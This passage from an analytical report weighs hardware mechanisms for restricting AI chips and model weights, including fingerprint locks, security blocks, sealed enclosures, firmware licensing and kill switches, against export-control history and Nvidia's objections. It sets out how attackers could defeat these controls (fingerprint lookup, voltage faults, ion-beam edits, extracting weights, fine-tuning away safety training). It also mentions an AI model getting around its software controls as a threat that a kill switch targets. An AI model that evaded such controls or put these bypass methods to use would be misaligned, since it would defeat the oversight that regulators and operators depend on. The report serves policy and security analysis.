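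Emulation is probably the most worrying attack, because it needs no training data and loses no accuracy. At half speed, an attacker needs about twice as many chips to do the same work, which would deter few attackers. The real slowdown for zero-skipping may be even smaller, because the speed test used weights that were 99.5% zeros, while the accuracy tests set only 5 to 75% of them to zero.

### Hard locks and the authorised device

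A hard lock scrambles the weights with a key derived from the authorised chip's physical behaviour, which Clifford and colleagues call its fingerprint. They propose three kinds of fingerprint. A clock fingerprint counts the cycles a chip takes to do a series of additions, and a finite-precision fingerprint records the rounding errors in a series of calculations. The third uses the contents of on-chip memory at power-on, which vary between chips because of small manufacturing differences.

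The strength of the lock depends on how hard the fingerprint is to guess. For a small image classifier scrambled with their most thorough method, Clifford and colleagues give the time to try every possible fingerprint as

time = 1.3 × 2ᵇ seconds

where *b* is the number of unpredictable bits. A clock fingerprint has at most 20, so the search would take about 16 days on one processor. It would take longer for a large model, because the attacker has to run the model after each guess to see whether the weights are right. The memory fingerprint has more than 256 bits, which makes guessing hopeless, but the 2025 poster says it needs firmware support that is still missing.

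An attacker may be able to look up a clock fingerprint instead of guessing it. Chips of the same design can share one, as Nvidia's RTX 3090 and RTX A6000 did in the tests, and the paper prints the values for several common models. Renting the right kind of chip for a few minutes would also reveal the fingerprint. The finite-precision fingerprint changes with the version of the AI software, so an update could lock out a legitimate user.

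A hard lock gives little protection once an attacker has an authorised device and controls its software. The device unscrambles the weights as it loads the model, so the attacker can copy them from memory, or run the fingerprinting program and work out the key. A single dishonest customer could therefore produce an ordinary file that anyone can fine-tune, share and run on other chips. Clifford and colleagues suggest combining their locks with trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a processor meant to be unreadable even to the machine's owner. The lock would then be only as strong as that protection.

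Locking a model to particular hardware restricts where it can run but does not remove any of its capabilities. It could still help a developer who releases a model without its virology module and keeps the complete version for vetted laboratories. If the developer locked the complete version to those laboratories' machines, a thief who stole only the file could not easily use it.

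## Designs meant to make chip restrictions survive tampering

The attacks on the CMP 170HX and the Tegra X2 each exploited a weakness in one place, such as a flaw in one signed program or a check that an attacker could skip by lowering the voltage. In response, some researchers have proposed repeating the check thousands of times across a chip, or sealing the chip in an enclosure that reacts to tampering. No complete version of either design seems to exist yet, so the arguments for them rely on reasoning and estimates.

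### Thousands of small locks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across an AI chip. Each block takes over a simple job that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing packets of data, and does it only while it has recent permission from an authorizer, which might be a national regulator or a group of countries acting under a treaty. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch because the chip stops unless the authorizer keeps renewing the permission. A chip that waited for an "off" signal would be easier to defeat, since a thief could block the signal by keeping the chip in a shielded room with no internet connection.

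Permission works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, each block's usage allowance is zero. The allowance counts the operations the block may still do, so the chip can't yet do any useful work.
2. Each block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
3. A small processor on the chip collects the nonces, and the owner sends them to the authorizer.
4. The authorizer signs each nonce with a private key. The signed message is the licence.
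5. The block uses the matching public key to check the signature, and confirms that the licence is for its current nonce. If so, it adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and the block stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie estimates that a new 128-bit nonce has about a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of matching any of 36 trillion earlier ones. The processor that carries the messages doesn't need to be secure, because it can't forge a signature.

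A block's random-number generator can be tiny, at about 70 transistors. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block and compares 10,000 blocks with Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors:

40,000 × 10,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

The arithmetic is correct, although it treats a share of the transistors as a share of the area. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors looks tight once designers add defences against voltage faults and against attackers who measure a circuit's power use. Power measurements are less of a concern for Petrie's main design than Ansari implies, because its blocks store no secrets that such measurements could reveal. The blocks could also be larger, since at four times the size they would take up only 2% of the chip. Fitting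 them into the layout may be harder than finding the area, and Petrie acknowledges that they could complicate the chip's physical design.

Petrie's design puts the public key in the chip's masks, making it part of the wiring. The key doesn't have to be secret, but it must be protected from replacement. If the factory wrote it into antifuses after manufacture, someone could write the wrong key by accident or on purpose. An attacker who learned to program the antifuses, as Kate did with the CMP 170HX's fuses, might also corrupt the key. Changing a key in the wiring would mean editing every block.

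But the authorizer can't replace the key either. If the private key leaks, any chip made from those masks will accept forged licences for as long as it works. Petrie suggests limiting the damage by giving each batch of chips its own key, but with the key in the wiring, each batch would need at least one new mask.

### Editing or disturbing 10,000 blocks

In most computer security, an attacker has to succeed only once. Petrie argues that security blocks reverse this, because the attacker has to get past every block without damaging the chip. His main concern is a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips, and so could spend up to $100,000 on each.

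The argument is strong for edits with an ion beam. Suppose again that each edit takes an hour and costs $400. Bypassing 10,000 blocks would then cost $4 million per chip and take one instrument almost 14 months. At that rate, an attacker with $100,000 would have to finish each edit in about 90 seconds. Even if each edit had a 99.9% chance of success, the chance that all 10,000 succeeded would be about 1 in 22,000.

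That last figure may understate the attacker's chances, because it assumes that one failed edit ruins the whole chip. An attacker could try turning off the damaged multiprocessors, as Nvidia does with defective ones. An H100 has 132 multiprocessors, so spreading 10,000 blocks evenly among them would put about 76 in each. If each edit had a 99.9% chance of success, about 93% of the multiprocessors would still work. Designers could prevent this by placing many of the blocks in parts that the whole chip depends on, such as the connections to memory.

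Redundancy helps much less against voltage faults, because one disturbance can reach every block at once. Suppose that each disturbance gives any one block a 1% chance of accepting a forged licence. If the blocks that accept one keep their allowance while the attacker continues, the average number still locked after *n* attempts is

10,000 × 0.99ⁿ

The expected number of blocks still locked falls below one after about 920 attempts, compared with an average of 100 attempts to unlock a single block. Having 10,000 blocks would therefore multiply the attacker's work by about nine.

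Petrie proposes two defences that would make this attack much harder. Each block could run its checks at random times, which would make any one disturbance less likely to succeed. Detectors could also reset a block's allowance when they sense a fault, so the attacker would lose earlier progress. A disturbance that restarted the chip would also erase that progress. The design therefore depends heavily on good detectors, and the detectors in the RP2350 microcontroller missed enough faults for attacks to succeed.

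### Flaws and keys that all the blocks share

Having many blocks doesn't help against an attack that works on all of them in the same way. If the blocks share a design, a mistake in how they check signatures will be present in every block on every chip. An attacker who found it might unlock further chips with almost no extra effort, as with the flaw Pry found in Nvidia's signed firmware. A stolen signing key is even more useful, because an attacker can use it to issue valid licences without tampering with any chip.

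Petrie anticipates both problems. His answer to design flaws is to mix several kinds of block on each chip, so that one mistake unlocks only some of them. He suggests these variations:

- Some blocks could use other signature methods, including ones that should resist quantum computers.
- Some could count the licences they have used instead of generating random numbers. Each licence would program one antifuse, so daily licences over five years would need about 2,000 of them.
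- Some could share a secret key with the authorizer.
- Some could avoid cryptography altogether. Each would store 10,000 secret bits in antifuses, and a valid licence would have to give the 50 bits that the nonce asks for.

Petrie's estimate for the blocks without cryptography looks too optimistic. He calculates that an attacker who had recorded five years of roughly monthly licences would know at most half the bits and would need about 2²⁵ guesses, which take a year at one per second. But if the block gives a new nonce after each failed attempt, the attacker has a three-in-four chance of getting each bit right, because they know half the bits and each guess at the others has an even chance of being correct. The chance of getting all 50 right is 0.75⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million. At two seconds per attempt, that takes about six weeks on average. A larger store of secret bits would fix this.

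To protect the signing keys, Petrie proposes that several independent parties share control, so that a thief would have to compromise more than one of them. They would keep the keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign messages without revealing the key. This would be difficult at the scale he assumes, a million chips with two licences per block per day. At 10,000 blocks per chip, that is 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 per second. Signing would have to be automatic at that rate, and an attacker might find it easier to trick the system that approves requests than to steal a key. Longer licences would require fewer signatures. Ansari rates a related idea, requiring several parties to approve a training run, as speculative. He notes that nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen if one party doesn't respond.

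Neither diverse blocks nor shared keys would stop someone from adding a backdoor during design or manufacture. To address this, Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie describes a design but reports no fabricated chip. The signature checker and random-number generator have published designs, so the main uncertainties are whether thousands of blocks can be built into a working AI chip and how well they would withstand attack.

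### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a smaller chip, called a guarantee processor, that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. The processor could issue signed statements about the AI chip's work, for example that a developer trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation. It could also enforce rules by blocking certain work on the AI chip. A software update could change the rules, perhaps only if several states signed the update, and the processor could block a chip whose owner had not installed an update for three months.

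*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two kinds of enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has interfered with it, while a tamper-responsive one disables the chip. A responsive enclosure might detect interference with a mesh of fine conductors in its walls, since cutting or drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in voltage or temperature, and a battery would keep them running when the main power was off.

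The enclosure could disable the chip with a surge from a charged capacitor or by igniting a reactive material on its surface. It could also program antifuses spread throughout the chip. If programming them could only disable circuits, the design would follow Kate's rule that changing a fuse should never add a function. The chipmaker would have to design the antifuses into the chip, while the capacitor could be added to existing products.

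AI chips are difficult to seal in an enclosure. Some produce up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure must let out without leaving an opening for a probe. Ideally nobody would open the enclosure for repairs, so one with many chips would need spares inside. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the data on an H100's NVLink connections would take the equivalent of about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting its memory traffic about 11%. Special circuits could do the encryption, but Ansari considers the total overhead of routing all of a chip's data through a second processor an open question.

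According to Petrie and Aarne, published research suggests that the best enclosures are very hard to defeat, but states probably can. They say the cost to a state of each additional device is difficult to estimate, so it is unclear whether a state could practically unlock 10,000 chips this way.

Ansari considers one enclosure easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but it is also a single point of failure. The two designs could work together. Petrie lists enclosures among the extra protections for a chip with security blocks. An attacker who opened the enclosure would still have to get past the security blocks.

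New hardware would also take years to have an effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to build these features into the leading AI chips, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in frontier development. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes an approach that depends less on secure chips. It would record network traffic outside the chips and use separate, simpler hardware for the most security-critical steps. This could help inspectors detect a violation, but would not by itself stop the chips from running.

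### Licences enforced by firmware

A firmware update could add licensing to some existing chips much sooner. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, estimates that this could happen within a year on chips that already have secure boot, protection against reinstalling older firmware, and a small amount of secure memory. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has all three, although Petrie doesn't know how much of the secure memory is free.

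In this scheme, called offline licensing, each licence is for one chip and allows a set number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵, which is about a week at typical chip speeds. The firmware checks that the regulator signed the licence, that the licence is for this chip, and that its number is higher than any accepted before. It then records the number and counts down the cycles until the chip needs another licence.

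An owner who could restore an old copy of the chip's record of used licences could use one licence forever. Petrie suggests recording each licence in spare fuses, which can't be reset, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If it had 100 and needed to work for five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a new random number each time it started, much as the security blocks do.

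The firmware is the main weakness, as it was on the mining cards. Petrie warns that if the manufacturer signs one flawed version, chips that never received a later update can keep running it. An attacker with physical access might also use a voltage fault to make secure boot accept altered firmware. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that firmware restrictions would reduce the number of working smuggled chips, though they would not provide perfect security. Licensing could achieve that reduction if many smugglers or their customers lacked the skill to remove it, but it would probably stop very few of them if someone released an easy unlocking tool.

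### An external kill switch

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, addresses the risk that an AI model could get around software meant to control it. In its design, a monitor outside the chip sends a 64-byte message, which a small circuit looks for in data on its way to memory. The circuit checks the message with a stored secret key, uses a counter to reject repeats, and then disables or slows the chip. The operating system and the AI model can't see or control the circuit.

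Forzani wrote a detailed circuit description and verified it with two small graphics processor designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. Checking a message took about 1,376 clock cycles, roughly a microsecond at the speed of a modern AI chip. He estimates that the security circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a graphics processor's area. He also tried hiding the message in ordinary-looking sentences, but statistical analysis could detect them, and the decoding program behaved differently from normal AI work.

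This design gives much less protection against a chip's owner. The chip runs normally until the message arrives, so an owner who controls the connections could block the message. A laboratory might also extract the stored key. If many chips shared the key, anyone who had it could turn them off, or turn them back on after the monitor had disabled them.

Related work at Princeton studies how best to slow a chip without shutting it down. In *The AI Kill Switch*, Malek (2026) simulated cuts to different parts of a graphics processor's memory system and found that reducing the number of available shared-memory banks limited performance effectively. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, 2026) describes four adjustable limits. Restricting a resource to an eighth of its normal level cut performance by up to 80%, and the chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000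 cycles. An owner could make up for an 80% cut with about five times as many chips if the work divided well among them.

### Maturity and weakest points

Ansari rates proposals for controlling AI hardware on a four-point scale. Currently deployable mechanisms have working prototypes or are already in use, and near-term ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Mechanisms that require research and development (R&D) are plausible but have no working prototype, and speculative ones have no clear way to be built.

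| Proposal | What it is meant to prevent | Ansari's rating | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded security blocks | Large-scale use of stolen or smuggled chips, even after physical attacks | Requires R&D | A flaw or signing key shared by all the blocks |
| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | False claims about a chip's work, and work that breaks agreed rules | Requires R&D | One enclosure, which a state could probably defeat |
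| Firmware-based offline licensing | Use of chips without a regulator's approval | Near-term if built on existing security features; requires R&D to resist states | Flawed firmware, or a voltage fault at startup |
| Princeton kill switch | An AI model getting around software controls | Not rated; the nearest category, remote disablement, requires R&D | A blocked message or an extracted key |

Ansari doesn't rate Petrie's firmware design separately, so the entry for that design uses Ansari's rating for remote licensing in general. The Princeton thesis came out six days after Ansari's paper. The thesis's circuit description is a step towards a prototype, but a test on two small processors is far from showing that the circuit would work in a commercial AI chip.

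Ansari argues that tampering by a state should at least leave evidence that inspectors can find, as in international nuclear inspections. A tamper-evident enclosure can provide that evidence, but it helps only in countries that let inspectors examine the chips. A chip that disables itself does not depend on inspections. Ansari considers remote disablement technically possible with further research but politically speculative, because many governments would object to giving others control over their chips.

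### Restricting use without removing knowledge

Security blocks, offline licensing and the Princeton kill switch act on the whole chip, so they stop or slow harmless work too. None of the designs in this section removes a specific kind of knowledge from an AI model.

A guarantee processor could be more selective, because it could monitor the chip's computations. For example, it could limit the computation used to train a model, or require safety tests during large training runs. These rules apply to classes of workload, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the device can't detect what someone will do with a result, such as whether a user who finds software vulnerabilities will repair or exploit them.

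These designs come closest to restricting particular knowledge when they allow a chip to run only approved model weights. Petrie lists this as future work for security blocks, and Petrie and colleagues describe a similar use for guarantee processors. A regulator could approve a model that its developer had trained on filtered data, and the chip would reject a fine-tuned version because its weights had changed. But this check would not establish whether the approved model lacked the hazardous knowledge. As with hard-wired models, the restriction also would not cover copies of the weights on other chips.

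## What permanence costs when needs, rules or knowledge change

If an attacker can't remove a restriction, the manufacturer usually can't either. This becomes a problem if the government withdraws the rule behind the restriction, or if the restriction interferes with something else on the chip. Both have happened with Nvidia's AI chips.

### Export rules for the H20 and H200

Nvidia began selling the H20 in China in late 2023. The chip does arithmetic much more slowly than the H100, to comply with new US limits on processing power. In 2025 the US government halted H20 sales, which lowered Nvidia's revenue forecast by about $8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The government was approving sales again by August, but few customers came back. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025)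 puts H20 sales at only about $50 million in a later quarter and says Beijing was reportedly steering state bodies away from Nvidia's chips.

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 significantly outperforms the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule controlled sales without changing the chip's functions. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including independent testing in the US, a 25% tariff, and a cap on shipments to China at half the number shipped to US customers. Beijing also restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

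Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in October 2026. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* notes that the company gave no reason. By early December, Congress was close to restricting sales by law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the one after the H200's, for at least 18 months.

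If the H20's cuts are permanent, as Nvidia said the A800's slower links were, Nvidia couldn't have turned its unsold H20s back into H100s for customers elsewhere when the US halted sales. The H20s already in China would also have stayed at about 15% of an H100's 16-bit speed after the US allowed the H200, even though their owners could now apply to buy that much faster chip. With an adjustable limit, Nvidia could have sent those owners an update, and the government could have charged a fee for it. The H200s in Hong Kong were easier to deal with because they had no cuts, so Nvidia's customers in any permitted country could use them.

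A permanent cut to the H200's speed would have suited the US government better after November 2026, because the H200s already in China will keep their full speed whatever the government decides next. But a cut helps only if it affects the function that later rules restrict. Nvidia slowed the H800's links between chips to comply with the 2022 rules. The 2023 rules then limited processing power, which the H800s already in China kept.

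A major change to a chip's architecture typically takes two to three years, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. US policy on chip exports changed direction three times between early 2025 and January 2026. A manufacturer that designed a chip around the rules of early 2025 might therefore have nobody to sell it to when it is ready.

### A memory repair that looked like tampering

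Nvidia's H100-generation chips reach their memory through many separate channels, and sometimes one fails. An Nvidia security advisory describes a repair for some of these chips. Diagnostic software run before a customer returns a chip burns fuses that permanently switch off the faulty channel. The chip then works normally, and the customer doesn't have to send it back.

The repair could make a chip fail attestation, the process for checking that nobody has altered it. The chip reports measurements of its hardware and firmware, and a verifier compares them with expected values. Burning the fuses changed the measurements, and drivers older than version 550.127.05 did not recognize the new values, so the check could produce the same kind of error as tampering would. Nvidia said this was not a security vulnerability and told customers to update the driver. It also suggested showing the advisory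 to their security teams, who might otherwise suspect a breach.

The fuses worked as Nvidia intended, but the driver treated a legitimate change as an illegitimate one. Nvidia could correct this mistake because the driver was easy to replace. If the list of acceptable measurements had been wired into the chip, repaired chips would have failed the check permanently. A chip that disabled itself after a failed check would have been worse still, because the repair would have permanently disabled it.

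### Chips already in use

Outsiders may find a flaw in a restriction years after the chip goes on sale, as they did with the CMP 170HX. If the flaw is in the silicon, the manufacturer can fix it only by making new chips. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop built-in usage meters, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become widespread. The total is five and a half to eight years. Ansari warns that chipmaking may be less concentrated by then, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to include the restriction.

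Old chips also stay useful for a long time. Asianet Newsable quotes the Institute for Progress as finding that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips, the H100's generation, in December 2025. Nvidia had introduced that generation in 2022 and was already selling its successor. The 80 GB version of the A100, a chip from 2020, still cost more than $11,000 in 2026. These facts suggest that a service life of five years or more is common, though they don't give an average.

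Rapid growth makes old chips matter less in relative terms. Suppose total computing capacity doubles every year, every new chip has the restriction, and no old chip breaks. The share of capacity without the restriction after *t* years is then

share = 1 ÷ 2ᵗ

This gives one-eighth after three years and one-sixteenth after four. But the amount of unrestricted capacity hasn't fallen. Anyone who could train a dangerous model on those chips at the start can still do so four years later, so restricting new chips only helps against models that need more computation than the old chips can supply.

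People who would refuse any update also have some of the old chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025.

### What medicine and science would lose

*No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a 2025 Nvidia blog post against built-in controls, lists CT and MRI scanners, DNA sequencers and air-traffic radar systems among the machines that contain the company's graphics processors. Turning a scanner's readings into an image and training a model on viral genomes both take huge numbers of multiplications and additions, so a chip that does one quickly can generally do the other quickly too. Outside observers can also have trouble telling such uses apart. Ansari points out that power consumption alone doesn't distinguish AI training from climate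 simulation or molecular dynamics.

Restricting a capability can hurt other users more than the intended targets. Nvidia cut the H20's double-precision performance even more than its performance in the 16-bit arithmetic that AI uses, so a Chinese weather laboratory that bought one could have lost more performance than an AI company did.

A developer that hosts a modular model like the one Roland and colleagues built can be much more selective, because it can set access for each customer. A burned fuse affects a chip no matter who owns it. If a vaccine laboratory with access to the virology module later failed a check, the developer could withdraw that access the same day.

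Vetting also burdens honest customers. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a sales executive whose company supplies the region said that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. He supported the aim but worried about "vilifying an entire region". A customer who waits for a licence may still eventually get a fully working chip, but vetting cannot restore functions that have been permanently cut from a chip.

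Researchers in poorer countries may find vetted access harder to get. Gomes cites a count showing that only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer graphics processors. He argues that many other countries depend on openly released models they can run themselves. A biologist in one of those countries may have only the version with the knowledge removed.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

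Nvidia published its post in English and Chinese in August 2025. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*, China's internet regulator had announced days earlier that it was investigating whether the H20 had features that could track it or shut it down. Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese buyers, though that doesn't make its arguments wrong.

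Nvidia argues mainly that a switch that lets a manufacturer or government disable a chip also gives hackers something to attack, and that a single successful attack could disable a great many chips. It compares such a switch with the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government was to have access to the keys so it could read encrypted messages when needed. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, and users distrusted it. Nvidia also rejects the comparison with the feature for erasing a stolen phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use that feature and controls it.

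Critics replied that Nvidia was arguing against something the main bill in Congress did not require. The Chip Security Act is about finding out where chips are. Transformer describes one method, in which a server at a known location sends a message to the chip and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light,

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that would rule out mainland China. The method doesn't reveal the chip's exact position or the data it is processing, and nobody can use it to turn the chip off.

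It could also work on many existing chips. According to estimates reported by Transformer, the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months. The method would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips, according to two people familiar with its operations.

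Nvidia had some support. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even location checks would make chips less secure. Industry groups called the requirements burdensome and asked for a technical review first. The bill's sponsors, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, conceded in a letter that "no tool is foolproof". They argued that new ways to prevent diversion would still help American companies by letting them sell with less worry and opening new markets.

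### The text and status of the Chip Security Act

The bill's history gives Nvidia's worry more basis than its critics allow. Lilly's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips* reports that an early version would have stopped diverted chips from starting up. The *Chip Security Act*, which Cotton introduced in May 2025, dropped this provision but told the Commerce Department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If the department judged such a method appropriate, it would have had to require it within two years of finishing the study.

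A later version of the bill seems to have addressed the problem. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The fund, which supports the bill, says this forbids kill switches. As quoted, though, the clause only keeps the bill from requiring them, so a manufacturer could still build one voluntarily.

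The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have either location tracking or some form of inventory monitoring, according to Eastland. A committee voted 42 to 0 for the House bill on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025). By November the Senate had included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put it in the final package. It was not yet law, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

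Nvidia had by then changed its position on tracking. On 30 November it said that companies outside the US that rent out AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its free software for checking their location and identity. Martin reports that the software already monitored more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Eastland notes that an industry group including Nvidia had earlier called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The new policy undercuts that claim but not Nvidia's case against kill switches, since Fleet Intelligence is software that Nvidia can patch.

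### A switch and a permanent cut

Most of Nvidia's security argument applies only to a switch that somebody can operate. If the factory permanently removes a function, there is no shutdown command for a hacker to send or for a government to threaten to use during a dispute. Customers can also test the chip before they buy it and know that it won't get worse. Nvidia's conduct fits this distinction, because it has sold cut-down chips for years while opposing control over chips after their sale.

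Nvidia's complaint that a hard-wired switch would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control" also applies to permanently removing a capability. The company praises the quick response to Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors, but much of that response was software and firmware updates. An operator who wrongly shuts down a hospital's chips can turn them back on, but the hospital needs new chips if the factory burned the wrong fuse.

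The choice depends on three chances and three costs, which a simple comparison can make explicit:

cost of a permanent cut = *p* · *V*

cost of a switch = *q* · *H* + *s* · *D*

Here *p* is the chance that people will have good reason to want the function back during the chip's life, and *V* is what it would then be worth. For a switch, *q* is the chance that the wrong person turns the function on, *H* is the harm that follows, *s* is the chance that someone wrongly turns working chips off, and *D* is the damage from that. (Both sides leave out the chance that someone breaks the restriction by force.)

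Nobody can estimate these values reliably, but the H20 export rules changed within months, which suggests that *p* is high for export limits. It is probably much lower for instructions on making a nerve agent, which few people will ever have a good reason to want back. Permanent removal therefore makes most sense for certain kinds of knowledge, which fuses can't remove.

### Unlearning that fails after release

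A developer can easily correct a model while it hosts the only copy. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of one of its models with ten examples, for less than $0.20. A company that runs such a service can screen the training data its customers send or close the service.

Released weights can't be corrected this way. Early in 2024, Li and colleagues' tests suggested that unlearning was hard to reverse, but Łucki and colleagues reversed RMU before the end of the year. A developer that released an unlearned model in between could have published a better version, but people who had downloaded the first one could have kept using it. Gomes reports that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free tools let people run compressed versions on home computers,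 where no cloud company can monitor them.

The table compares what happens when a developer or manufacturer discovers a mistake after release.

| | Removed too much | Removed too little |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Developer goes back to the earlier weights | Developer replaces the model |
| Released weights | Users retrain the model or download a new version | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Chip with a permanent cut | Owner buys another chip | Manufacturer changes only future chips |
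| Chip with a limit in firmware | Manufacturer loosens the limit with an update | Manufacturer tightens it, if the owner installs the update |

For released weights, removing too much is the safer mistake, because users can correct it themselves. O'Brien and colleagues chose to err in this direction when they filtered their training data. But if a vaccine laboratory restores the missing biology by fine-tuning, anyone who obtains the new weights can use them, so the laboratory has to guard its copy as carefully as the developer would have guarded an unfiltered model.
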